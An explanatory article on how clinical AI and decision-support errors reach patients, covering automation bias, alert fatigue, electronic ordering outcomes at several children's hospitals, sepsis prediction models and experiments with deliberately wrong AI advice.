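# How interface design and workflow decide whether AI errors cause harm, and how to test for it

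## What stands between a wrong AI output and a harmed person?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians alerts, predictions, drafts or recommendations about a particular patient. Older forms warn a doctor who prescribes two drugs that interact. Newer ones read X-rays, write up consultations and propose diagnoses. The current guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), uses the term broadly, repeating a 2014 federal list that also includes order sets, documentation templates and patient summaries. All of these tools make mistakes, but a mistake harms a patient only if someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and everyone who comes afterwards misses it too. Interface design and workflow influence each of those steps.

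Felländer-Tsai, Loutfi and colleagues (2026), in *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare*, describe a case in which an AI program and three doctors all missed a dislocated shoulder. An elderly patient came in after a fall with a painful, stiff left shoulder. The AI program read the emergency X-ray and identified a fracture of the upper arm bone, with the pieces still in place. The radiologist examined the images, agreed, and did not mention a dislocation in the report. The emergency physician, who admitted to having little experience with X-rays, trusted the report. The orthopaedic surgeon heard about the fracture from colleagues and recommended follow-up in two weeks. New X-rays at that visit showed the dislocation, and a review of the first set showed that it had been there from the start. The patient was left with a complete tear of the rotator cuff, the tendons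 that hold and turn the shoulder, and lost much of the arm's movement.

One case cannot show that the radiologist would have found the dislocation without the AI. Felländer-Tsai and colleagues blame anchoring, the pull of a first finding on every later judgement, but whether readers look less carefully once software has pointed at something is a question they raise and do not test. The case is more useful for its sequence. Five things had to happen in a row:

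1. The model erred. It marked a fracture and left the dislocation unmarked.
2. The error reached a person, here the radiologist.
3. That person accepted it, in this case as the whole answer.
4. Nobody caught it later. The emergency physician and the surgeon both worked from the radiologist's conclusion.
5. The patient came to harm.

Catching an error at any step can protect the patient, but sometimes this happens very late. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes the case of a London man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with tonsillitis. His general practice used Annie, a tool from the company Anima Health that drafts summaries of incoming documents. Annie's summary wrongly listed chest pain, probable angina and type 2 diabetes, along with drug doses and the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". A staff member noticed the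 mistake and began a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. The man then received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. The day after he opened it, a nurse at a routine blood test questioned the diagnosis, and they went through his notes together and found the summary.

A spokesman for the health service called this a one-off human error. That is a fair description of the click, but the reviewer had read the output and disbelieved it, which is what people usually want from a human in the loop. The false record was still filed because the software let a user file the draft unchanged. "Accepts" in the third step therefore has to refer to what the user does with an output, whether or not the user believes it.

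The patient is often the last person who can catch an error. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports a warning from Healthwatch England, the statutory patient watchdog, about AI scribes, which transcribe consultations and write them up. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", and a patient was told they had the nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. Healthwatch found that patients are often the ones who notice such errors. Relying on them is a weak safeguard. A health service employee pointed out to Nolan that many elderly or less literate patients might never know anything was wrong.

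### Automation bias

The third step is known as automation bias, a term that long predates AI scribes. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and Kathleen Mosier, at NASA's Ames research centre, studied how people use automated aids in aircraft cockpits. *Automation bias*, a paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for the errors people make when they rely on automated cues instead of watching and checking for themselves. The term also describes the tendency to accept automated output with less checking than the evidence warrants. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, and an omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The shoulder patient suffered from an omission error, because no software flagged the dislocation and no doctor looked for it.

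In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds of error. Eighty students flew simulated flights, following a moving target with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map never did. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

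Students who had the aid still did better on average, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it. But in the same sessions, the aid produced misses that hardly occurred without it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* found the same mix of benefit and harm in a medical task, where correct decision support cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. The overall accuracy of the person and machine together can therefore improve even as a new kind of error appears.

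Students with a joystick have little at stake, but professionals make these errors too. Mosier and colleagues put trained pilots through similar scenarios in airline-type cockpits. They tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, though that comparison was made after the fact and may only pick out the more careful pilots. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that would be expected in such a situation but had not been there, which is a concern for anyone who reconstructs an incident by asking the people involved.

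*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an eye-tracking experiment on omission errors in medicine, with ten British breast-screening readers. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% when they worked alone and 39% with the AI's prompts. The experiment was small and used far more AI errors than a clinic would see, so Sánchez treats the result only as a signal. Regulators have also adopted the vocabulary of this research. The FDA guidance defines commission and omission errors much as Skitka did, and the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of automation bias.

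Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. Alberdi et al. (2009) object that the term "over-reliance" implies a cause. It suggests that the user is lazy or gullible, so organisations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address all the causes. The objection is fair, so the term is best used only for the outcome, with the cause left open. Someone reading a medical scan may miss a cancer that the software left unmarked, either because they trusted the software too much or because its marks drew their eye to another part of the image.

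Underreliance gets less attention, perhaps because it doesn't produce an embarrassing document. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with GPT-4 may have dismissed correct suggestions or written poor prompts, but the trial did not test either explanation.

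### The arithmetic of harm

The five steps multiply:

*expected harms = outputs × error rate × acceptance rate of wrong outputs × share not caught later × chance of harm*

For an alerting system, the absence of an alert has to count as an output. Otherwise, the sum leaves out omission errors. The table shows the calculation for two models, using only invented numbers.

| Step | Model A | Model B |
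|---|---|---|
| Software produces an output | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| The output is wrong | 400 (4%) | 200 (2%) |
| The user accepts it | 120 (30%) | 140 (70%) |
| Nobody catches it later | 60 (50%) | 70 (50%) |
| The patient comes to harm | 6 (10%) | 7 (10%) |

Model B makes half as many mistakes but harms one more person, because users' acceptance of wrong outputs rises sharply, from 30% to 70%. If acceptance had stayed at 30%, model B would have caused three harms. At 60%, the two models would cause equal harm, since halving the error rate gains nothing if acceptance of the remaining errors doubles. The example shows that a better model can do more damage, but it gives no reason to expect that outcome from any particular upgrade.

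Figures for the whole chain are scarce. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners followed in 10%. The study is unusually complete because it follows the error through to treatment. Incident reports should fill in the last two steps of the chain, but they mostly don't. The Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) examined a sample of Pennsylvania's hospital incident reports and found very few that named AI as a cause. The authority warns against taking comfort from the low number, because staff may not know that a device uses AI, and when a clinician follows wrong advice,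 the mistake may surface only much later.

Could a hospital measure each factor separately and multiply? Only with care, because the factors depend on one another.

Lowering an AI system's error rate can make people less likely to catch the errors that remain. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, note that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once, and when they are at the end of a shift. The errors that survive an upgrade may also be harder to see. If a model no longer invents hospitals in Health City but still confuses two similar drug names, a reviewer is much less likely to notice the mistake.

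Later checks can depend on earlier ones too. In the shoulder case, the second and third doctors had only the first one's conclusion to go on, so the three were not independent safeguards. Skitka tested a version of this by adding a second crew member, who shared the job of monitoring the instruments and also did arithmetic problems. Pairs made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone. Explicit training about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but made no significant difference to omissions.

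Because of this dependence, multiplying average rates can give the wrong number of uncaught errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of model A's 400 wrong outputs are obvious and half are subtle. Users accept 10% of the obvious errors, and later checks catch 90% of those accepted. Users accept 50% of the subtle errors, and later checks catch only 10% of those. The averages are the same as before, 30% acceptance and a 50% catch rate, and multiplying them gives 60 uncaught errors. The actual total is 92, made up of 2 obvious errors and 90 subtle ones. The formula still works if each rate is measured only on the errors that got through the previous step. It fails when the acceptance rate comes from one study and the catch rate from another that covered a different kind of error.

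Urgency can raise both the chance that a user accepts a wrong output and the chance that it causes harm. In the FDA document, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics as *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency reasons that automation bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action, because the user has too little time to weigh other information. Many of these are also the situations in which a mistake does the most harm. The number of outputs can cause harm too. In one of the Pennsylvania events, a new AI program produced so many notifications that, according to the report, staff were slower to identify an urgent finding. This kind of harm doesn't require anyone to accept a wrong output, so the product does not include it.

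### Warier or better?

If a hospital puts a warning on the screen and users start to reject more of the AI's wrong advice, the warning may have worked, but users may also be rejecting more of all the advice, including the correct advice.

Signal detection theory, a tool from the psychology of perception, separates the two possibilities. It assumes that every output arouses some degree of suspicion in the user. Wrong outputs arouse more on average than right ones, but the two bell curves overlap, and the user rejects whatever falls above a personal threshold. Lowering the threshold raises the rejection rate for wrong and right advice alike. Discrimination, the ability to tell right output from wrong, is the distance between the two curves, and no movement of the threshold changes it. The usual measure of that distance is d′ ("d-prime"):

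*d′ = z(rate of rejecting wrong advice) − z(rate of rejecting right advice)*

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A user who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero, no matter how much advice they reject overall.

Suppose that before the warning, users reject 40% of wrong advice and 10% of right advice. The z values are −0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is about 1.03. After the warning, they reject 55% and 20%. The z values are 0.13 and −0.84, so d′ is about 0.97. The users have become warier but no better at telling right advice from wrong. Anyone who looked only at wrong advice would miss this and report an improvement from 40% to 55%. If users had kept their original d′ and simply become suspicious enough to reject 20% of right advice, they would have rejected about 57%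 of wrong advice, slightly more than they did after the warning.

Because most outputs are right, a warning can lead users to reject many more right outputs than wrong ones, which is easy to overlook. Apply those rates to 10,000 outputs of which 4% are wrong. With the warning, users reject 60 more wrong outputs but also 960 more right ones, or 16 for each additional error stopped. That might be worthwhile if the right outputs are routine reminders and the wrong ones are overdoses, but it would be terrible if the right outputs are sepsis alarms. The harm formula above counts only wrong outputs that get through, so a full account needs a second product for right outputs that users reject.

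In this simple form, d′ assumes that the two curves are equally wide. It also requires the rejection rates for both correct and wrong advice, so it cannot be calculated from a study that shows people only wrong advice.

Few studies of AI advice report d′, a signal-detection measure of how well people tell correct output from wrong output. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) tabulates 18 studies of how people handle AI output, many of them with deliberate errors, and lists signal-detection measures as the outcome of only one. The paper separates three things that the literature often conflates: skepticism (seeing that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it, with or without success) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). Skepticism can increase without a clear drop in reliance. One set of interventions in the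 review, which directed people's attention to sources, made participants more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific pieces of AI misinformation.

### Where model red teaming stops

Red teaming is a deliberate search for the ways a system can fail, done before those failures cause harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. Testers of an AI model write inputs meant to produce false or dangerous outputs, and then people or other models grade the outputs. A medical red team might enter a case history with a misleading lab value to see whether the model recommends the wrong drug.

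The exercise normally ends there, at the first link of the chain. It can show that a model can make a certain mistake, and if it includes enough ordinary cases alongside the hostile ones, it can help estimate an error rate. It doesn't cover how the mistake looks on the screen, who reads it at the end of a shift, or what information the next person has. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, divides the safety concerns in its literature into wrong recommendations that pass directly into care and harms that arise from the interaction, such as those from anchoring and time pressure. A test of the model alone can look only for the first kind. Of the two models in the table, such a test would favor model B.

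Testing Annie's model could well have revealed the invented hospital, but it would not have shown that a distracted reviewer could see the error, correct it, and still file the wrong version.

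## What did computerised alerts and electronic ordering show about design and harm?

Hospitals met these problems long before they had language models, when they began moving drug orders from paper to computers. In computerised physician order entry, a doctor selects a patient and enters the drug, the dose, how to give it, how often and for how long. The software checks the order against rules about doses, allergies and drug combinations, then sends it to the nurse and the pharmacy. If the order breaks a rule, the software may show an interruptive alert, a box that blocks further work until the doctor changes the order or overrides the warning. The rules are fixed and fairly simple, so harm from these systems usually came from the screen design, the local settings or the surrounding workflow.

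On average, electronic ordering seems to help. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies from acute care hospitals and found about half as many preventable drug injuries as with paper orders (risk ratio 0.47, 95% confidence interval 0.31 to 0.71). Most of those studies only compared a hospital before and after the change. The analysis also excluded studies of children, and the best-known failure of electronic ordering happened in a children's hospital.

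### Pittsburgh and Seattle

In October 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh switched the whole hospital to an electronic ordering system from Cerner in six days. Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, tested whether the switch had reduced deaths among children transferred from other hospitals for specialist care, but found that the death rate had risen from 2.80% (39 of 1,394) in the 13 months before it to 6.57% (36 of 548) in the five months after. After they adjusted for other risk factors, the odds of death were 3.28 times as high (confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55). At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 children would have died, about 21 fewer than did.

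The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006) reports that another study at the same hospital had found a significant improvement in adverse drug events. Anyone who tracked only those events would have considered the project a success.

Changes in workflow may explain what went wrong. Before the switch, doctors could write orders while a child was still on the way, and a nurse could get drugs straight from a dispensing machine near the bed. Afterwards, nobody could enter an order until the child had arrived and someone had registered them. The doctor then had to click through the screens, which took 10 to 20 clicks, study co-author Joseph Carcillo said in an interview for Relias Media's *Study*. The hospital had no working order sets, which are ready-made lists of the usual orders for a condition. A nurse had to activate each order, and the pharmacy had to review it before releasing the drug. While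 the pharmacist was using the record, Carcillo said, the doctor could not add anything to it, even if the child's condition had just worsened.

Each of these steps made some sense as a check on prescribing errors, but together they took time that a child in intensive care might not have. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) quotes the researchers as saying that staff had generally met the official time targets for antibiotics and other drugs before the switch. Afterwards, fewer than half of patients got critical antibiotics and infusions to support their circulation on time.

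All of this could happen even if the software were right about every drug. Tracing how wrong outputs harm patients misses correct orders that arrive too late, so anyone who tests such a system has to measure delay separately.

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same system in 2003. In *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006) compared its intensive care unit in the 13 months before and the 13 months after the change. The death rate fell from 4.22% to 3.46%, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Among children transferred from elsewhere, the group most similar to Pittsburgh's, the rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%, which was also not statistically significant.

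Leaders from the two hospitals had already gone over Pittsburgh's problems together, which gave Seattle an advantage. According to Del Beccaro and colleagues, Seattle used standard order sets to save time, kept a way to get emergency drugs outside the system, and pressed doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. The comparison is therefore closer to a test of Pittsburgh's lessons than a test of the same software in two similar hospitals. Seattle applied all the lessons at once, so nobody can say which of them mattered.

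### How much can a before-and-after comparison show?

A before-and-after study cannot separate the software's effects from those of anything else that changed at about the same time. In Pittsburgh, the five months after the switch ran through the winter, when more children might die anyway. The researchers compared matching five-month periods to check for this, and the increase remained. They also said that their design did not allow any claim about cause and effect, as The Hospitalist notes.

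The more serious difficulty is that the hospital changed so much at once. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, list five changes: computerised ordering, the ban on orders before arrival, the move to a central pharmacy, more physical distance between doctors and nurses, and new roles for staff throughout the hospital. The study can't show whether the software alone was dangerous, though it provides better, if still uncertain, evidence about the combined effect of all five changes.

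Five months may also be too short for staff to learn a new routine. Christopher Longhurst, who led the medical side of a later installation at Stanford's children's hospital, said in Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the whole Pittsburgh increase came in the first three months, and that the hospital later reversed it. If he is right, the timing would fit the explanation that staff were still adjusting, and new systems would need the closest monitoring in their first weeks. An annual average could hide an increase that early.

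Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, collected comments from seven experts and concluded that the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies were "almost non-comparable". The Pittsburgh study counted transferred children wherever in the hospital they went, while the Seattle study counted everyone in one unit, of whom only 284 had come from another hospital. The percentages for those 284 work out to about 12 deaths before the system was introduced and 10 after. That is too few to show that the system helped them, although an increase as large as Pittsburgh's would probably have been visible.

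A hospital in Minneapolis had one of the same obstacles as Pittsburgh, but deaths did not rise. Brunette, Tersteeg and colleagues, in *Implementation of Computerized Physician Order Entry for Critical Patients*, studied nearly 6,000 critically ill emergency patients before and after the hospital launched a system from Epic, another large vendor, in 2007. Doctors could not enter orders until the patient was in the room, which caused a delay of three to five minutes. Overall mortality was 10.32% in the year before the launch and 10.31% in the year after. However, staff kept most drugs in the treatment room and could give immediately life-saving ones on a spoken order. A slow ordering screen plausibly does most harm where staff cannot bypass it, but evidence from one hospital is not enough to confirm this. The share of patients discharged to their homes fell from 66.8% to 64.3%, so the change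 may not have been harmless.

The Minneapolis hospital later changed the parts that staff complained about. It began registering critical patients electronically before they arrived, so doctors could place about three quarters of orders in advance. It also removed a safety feature that made doctors retype their username and password for every drug.

Stanford used the same vendor as Pittsburgh and reported the opposite result, a 20% fall in hospital deaths. In an interview for Today's Hospitalist's *Finally, some good news about CPOE* (2010), Longhurst described 18 months of planning and a trial in which staff ran the new system alongside paper. The hospital kept orders for critically ill premature babies on paper for the first six months because it could not register those babies fast enough. It had identified this bottleneck, which Pittsburgh also had, before moving those orders to the new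 system. The fall in deaths is a correlation, and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford acknowledged in *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) that other improvements in care may have contributed.

Longhurst found no significant change in harm from drugs. He suspects the benefit came from speed, since urgent drugs, scans and lab results all arrived sooner after the order. If he is right, the time between order and treatment explains both the bad result in Pittsburgh and the good one at Stanford.

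### Errors that the screen made easier

Longhurst concluded that the software matters less than how a hospital puts it in. The evidence on deaths supports him, but some errors start with what is on the screen. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, studied a 750-bed teaching hospital where doctors had ordered drugs by computer since 1997. They followed doctors and nurses at work, held interviews and focus groups, and surveyed 261 junior doctors. They found 22 ways the system made prescribing errors more likely.

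One problem came from the list of doses, which accurately showed the sizes in which the pharmacy stocked each drug. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy bought 10 mg units, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors took that for the normal or minimum dose. In the survey, 73% of doctors had used the display within the past three months to work out a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed.

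Another problem came from how the system split a patient's drugs across screens. Ordering a new dose and cancelling the old one were separate tasks, and seeing all of a patient's drugs could take up to 20 screens. A doctor who changed a dose and overlooked the old order left the patient with both. About half of the doctors (51%) said the fragmented display had made them several hours late in cancelling a drug.

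Doctors could also easily enter orders for the wrong patient. The system listed names alphabetically in small type, and some screens did not show the patient's name. Fifty-five percent of the doctors reported trouble telling whose orders they were writing.

The allergy warnings appeared only after the doctor had placed the order. Doctors told the researchers that these late warnings encouraged them to leave allergy checks to the pharmacists, who reviewed every order and rejected about 4%. The warnings were meant as an extra check, but they led some doctors to check less themselves.

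Critics quickly objected, mainly that the researchers had studied a single hospital and a system first developed in the late 1960s (American Medical News, 2005). Koppel and colleagues accept the first point, and add that they measured what doctors said about risks, not injuries, and had no paper system for comparison. On the second, they note that the product once held as much as 60% of the market. The system's age probably affects the details more than the kinds of error. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, a later analysis based on 2,522 medication errors, still lists wrong doses, duplicate orders and orders that never reached the right place among the most common problems.

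### Alert fatigue

Vendors supply many warnings to catch bad orders. When most of these warnings prove irrelevant, clinicians pay less attention to them, which is known as alert fatigue.

Alert fatigue builds up in stages. A vendor writes rules for every worst case, and a hospital that turns them all on gets warnings about drug combinations that rarely hurt anyone, or about allergies the patient doesn't have. A doctor reads the first few and finds nothing to act on. After enough of these warnings, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, the doctor starts overriding them out of habit, without weighing each one. When a warning about a real danger appears in the same kind of box, the doctor closes it too. Bad timing makes this worse. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described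 dismissing alerts that popped up as they opened a chart to do something else.

*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that override rates for drug interaction warnings ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. It also describes a large academic hospital where staff received an average of 48 alerts per admission, and a later review judged 92% of those alerts clinically insignificant.

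We can't tell from the override rate alone whether those figures are less damning than they look or more. Of the 48 alerts, about 44 were insignificant and 4 mattered. A doctor who overrode exactly those 44 would have judged every alert correctly, with an override rate of 92%. Overriding 92% at random would produce the same rate, but the doctor would usually miss three or all four of the important alerts. This is the earlier distinction between wariness and discrimination, applied to warnings instead of advice.

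*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* makes a similar point, that an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a sound clinical decision. Asking users for a reason helps only a little in telling these apart. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports that users overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts (59.6%) about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reason was that they would repeat the blood pressure measurement, which may be good medical practice, but they may also have chosen that reason because it was the quickest way to close the alert.

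*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, discusses three ways to reduce alert overrides: ranking alerts by severity, requiring doctors to justify in writing any override of a severe alert, and using machine learning to suppress alerts based on each prescriber's past responses. Single-site studies have shown that each method is feasible, but not that it makes patients safer. If the machine-learning software learns from a doctor who has stopped reading alerts, it may hide warnings that the doctor was wrong to ignore.

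The case for simply removing alerts is the most straightforward. The hospital with 48 alerts per admission withdrew its system and redesigned it with stricter criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75% and made staff more willing to accept the rest. At Stanford, Longhurst's team concluded from the research that wrong doses harm children far more than drug interactions do, so they kept the dose warnings for doctors and sent the interaction warnings only to pharmacists. Removing the alerts that people override should reduce overrides almost by definition, so the hospital still has to check what happens to the patients whose alerts it removed.

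### Sepsis alarms

The same problem arose when hospitals began using predictive models for harder judgements. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic released a model that scores every patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Each hospital picks a threshold, and a score above it triggers an alert.

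Wong and colleagues tested the model independently at the University of Michigan in 2021. According to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, it caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, which means it would score a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't 63% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. *Transforming sepsis management* reports about 109 alerts for each true case.

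One flagged patient in eight has sepsis, but it takes 109 alerts to find a case. The first figure counts patients and the second counts alerts. The score updates every 15 minutes, so the same patient can cross the threshold repeatedly. Staff who respond once per flagged patient find a case in one of every eight responses. If they respond to every alert, the rate is closer to one in 109.

Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022. The old model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so it could "predict" sepsis after a doctor had already begun treating an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the new one as a different type of model, trained on each hospital's own data using a standard clinical definition of sepsis.

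*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems while the old model ran silently. The table gives the range of results across the four systems when thresholds were set so that each model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
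| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new model is clearly better, but most of its alerts are still false alarms. Staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis in the following 12 hours. The published rates imply that the model would flag about 5% of patients at MetroHealth in Cleveland and about 19% at Michigan. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts, but Wong and colleagues point out that this cannot make an alert more accurate.

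Hospitals also need different score thresholds to catch the same share of cases. To catch 60%, Michigan would have to set its threshold at 14 and Emory, in Georgia, at 37. A hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. Laboratory timing also matters, because the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count. The study excluded the 30% of Michigan sepsis cases that met the definition within that hour and before a blood count was available, so its accuracy figures don't cover those patients. A faster laboratory might help them more than a better model would.

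Using an alarm can also distort tests of its accuracy. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to do both, the patient may then be counted as having sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate. The overall rate of sepsis did not change with the new version, so the effect was probably not large. The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

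A rival system, TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), has better results than Epic's first model. *Transforming sepsis management* cites a prospective study of about 590,000 patients in five hospitals, in which about 27% of TREWS alerts were correct. That is only slightly above the best of the four site results for Epic's new model, and the studies covered different hospitals, so it would be rash to rank the two. The review also lists a high rate of false alarms and the need for calibration at each site among the limitations of TREWS. The system's AUC was 0.97 in internal tests but 0.88 in the prospective study, which is a good reason to distrust figures that come only from a developer's own data.

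### Testing the system a hospital actually runs

If local settings matter this much, a hospital needs to test its own installation. The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals, has long offered a test for drug orders. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* describes it. The hospital enters simulated patients in its own record system and orders drugs for them, as a doctor would. Some of the orders are dangerous, and researchers modelled these on real cases in which patients suffered serious harm or died. The hospital then records which orders its system warned about.

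According to Today's Hospitalist, electronic ordering systems in early simulations at 62 hospitals detected only half of the orders that would have killed a patient. In a later round with more than 200 hospitals, the systems still missed a third of the potentially fatal orders. The six best hospitals in the smaller study used six different vendors, and some of those vendors also supplied the lowest-scoring hospitals. Testing a product in the vendor's laboratory would have missed this variation, because it came from how each hospital had set the product up.

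This is an early form of pipeline testing, since it puts known errors into a live installation and counts how many get past the software. But it counts a warning as a success as soon as it appears. Stanford's decision to send interaction warnings only to pharmacists could look like a gap on the test, even if it was right. To find out whether a warning would have prevented harm, the test would also need to measure how doctors respond to it when they have already closed, say, forty others that day.

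## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Doctors override most of the alerts they see, and many of those overrides are justified. A good AI system's diagnoses are usually right, so doctors usually benefit from following them, and the danger lies in the minority that are wrong. Researchers study those cases by deliberately putting mistakes in the advice. In the experiments that measured this most directly, clinicians followed between a third and just over half of the wrong advice. Some groups did much worse, and a few were hardly affected by it.

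A clinician who gives the same wrong answer as an AI might have made that mistake without it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study of trainee radiologists, counts every such match as automation bias. To isolate the effect of the advice, researchers need to know how clinicians do on the same cases without it, and some of the best-known experiments lack that comparison.

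### Mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that he had expected the less experienced radiologists to be swayed but was surprised that the very experienced ones were too.

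The 60-point gap among inexperienced clinicians combines the harm from wrong suggestions, the help from right ones, and any difference in difficulty between the two sets of images. The harm can't be measured separately because nobody rated the images without suggestions.

The same figures give a rough idea of how well the radiologists could tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI suggested the correct rating, the inexperienced group overruled it on about 20% of images. When the AI was wrong, they chose the correct rating on 19.8% of images, so they overruled at least that share of wrong suggestions. This puts the lower bound for their d′, the measure of discrimination introduced earlier, at about zero. The true value could be higher, because they may also have rejected some wrong suggestions and then chosen another wrong rating. The inexperienced radiologists were therefore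 willing to disagree with the AI, but possibly no more willing when it was wrong. For the very experienced group, the same calculation gives a d′ of at least 0.8.

The eye-tracking experiment described earlier, in which British readers found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed, did include unaided readings. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience assessed 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. When the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity, the share of cancer-free cases that they correctly cleared, rose from 21% alone to 39% with the AI.

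AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these false alarms. The AI put three marks on a normal mammogram, with suspicion scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked the mammogram when reading it alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them. The AI may also have made readers less inclined to recall anyone, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. On the missed cancers, the readers' eyes settled on slightly fewer points per second (0.44, down from 0.47), but this change seems too small to explain the lost sensitivity by itself.

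In a 2026 study from Milan, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane's team altered 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category so that the errors would look plausible. Six breast radiologists, who did not know about the changes, followed 65 (36.1%) of the 180 altered ratings they saw before making their own decisions.

### Doctors trained to question AI

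In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. Half the doctors had access to the model's original recommendations, while the other half had access to versions in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations.

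Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence cited for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The doctor's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

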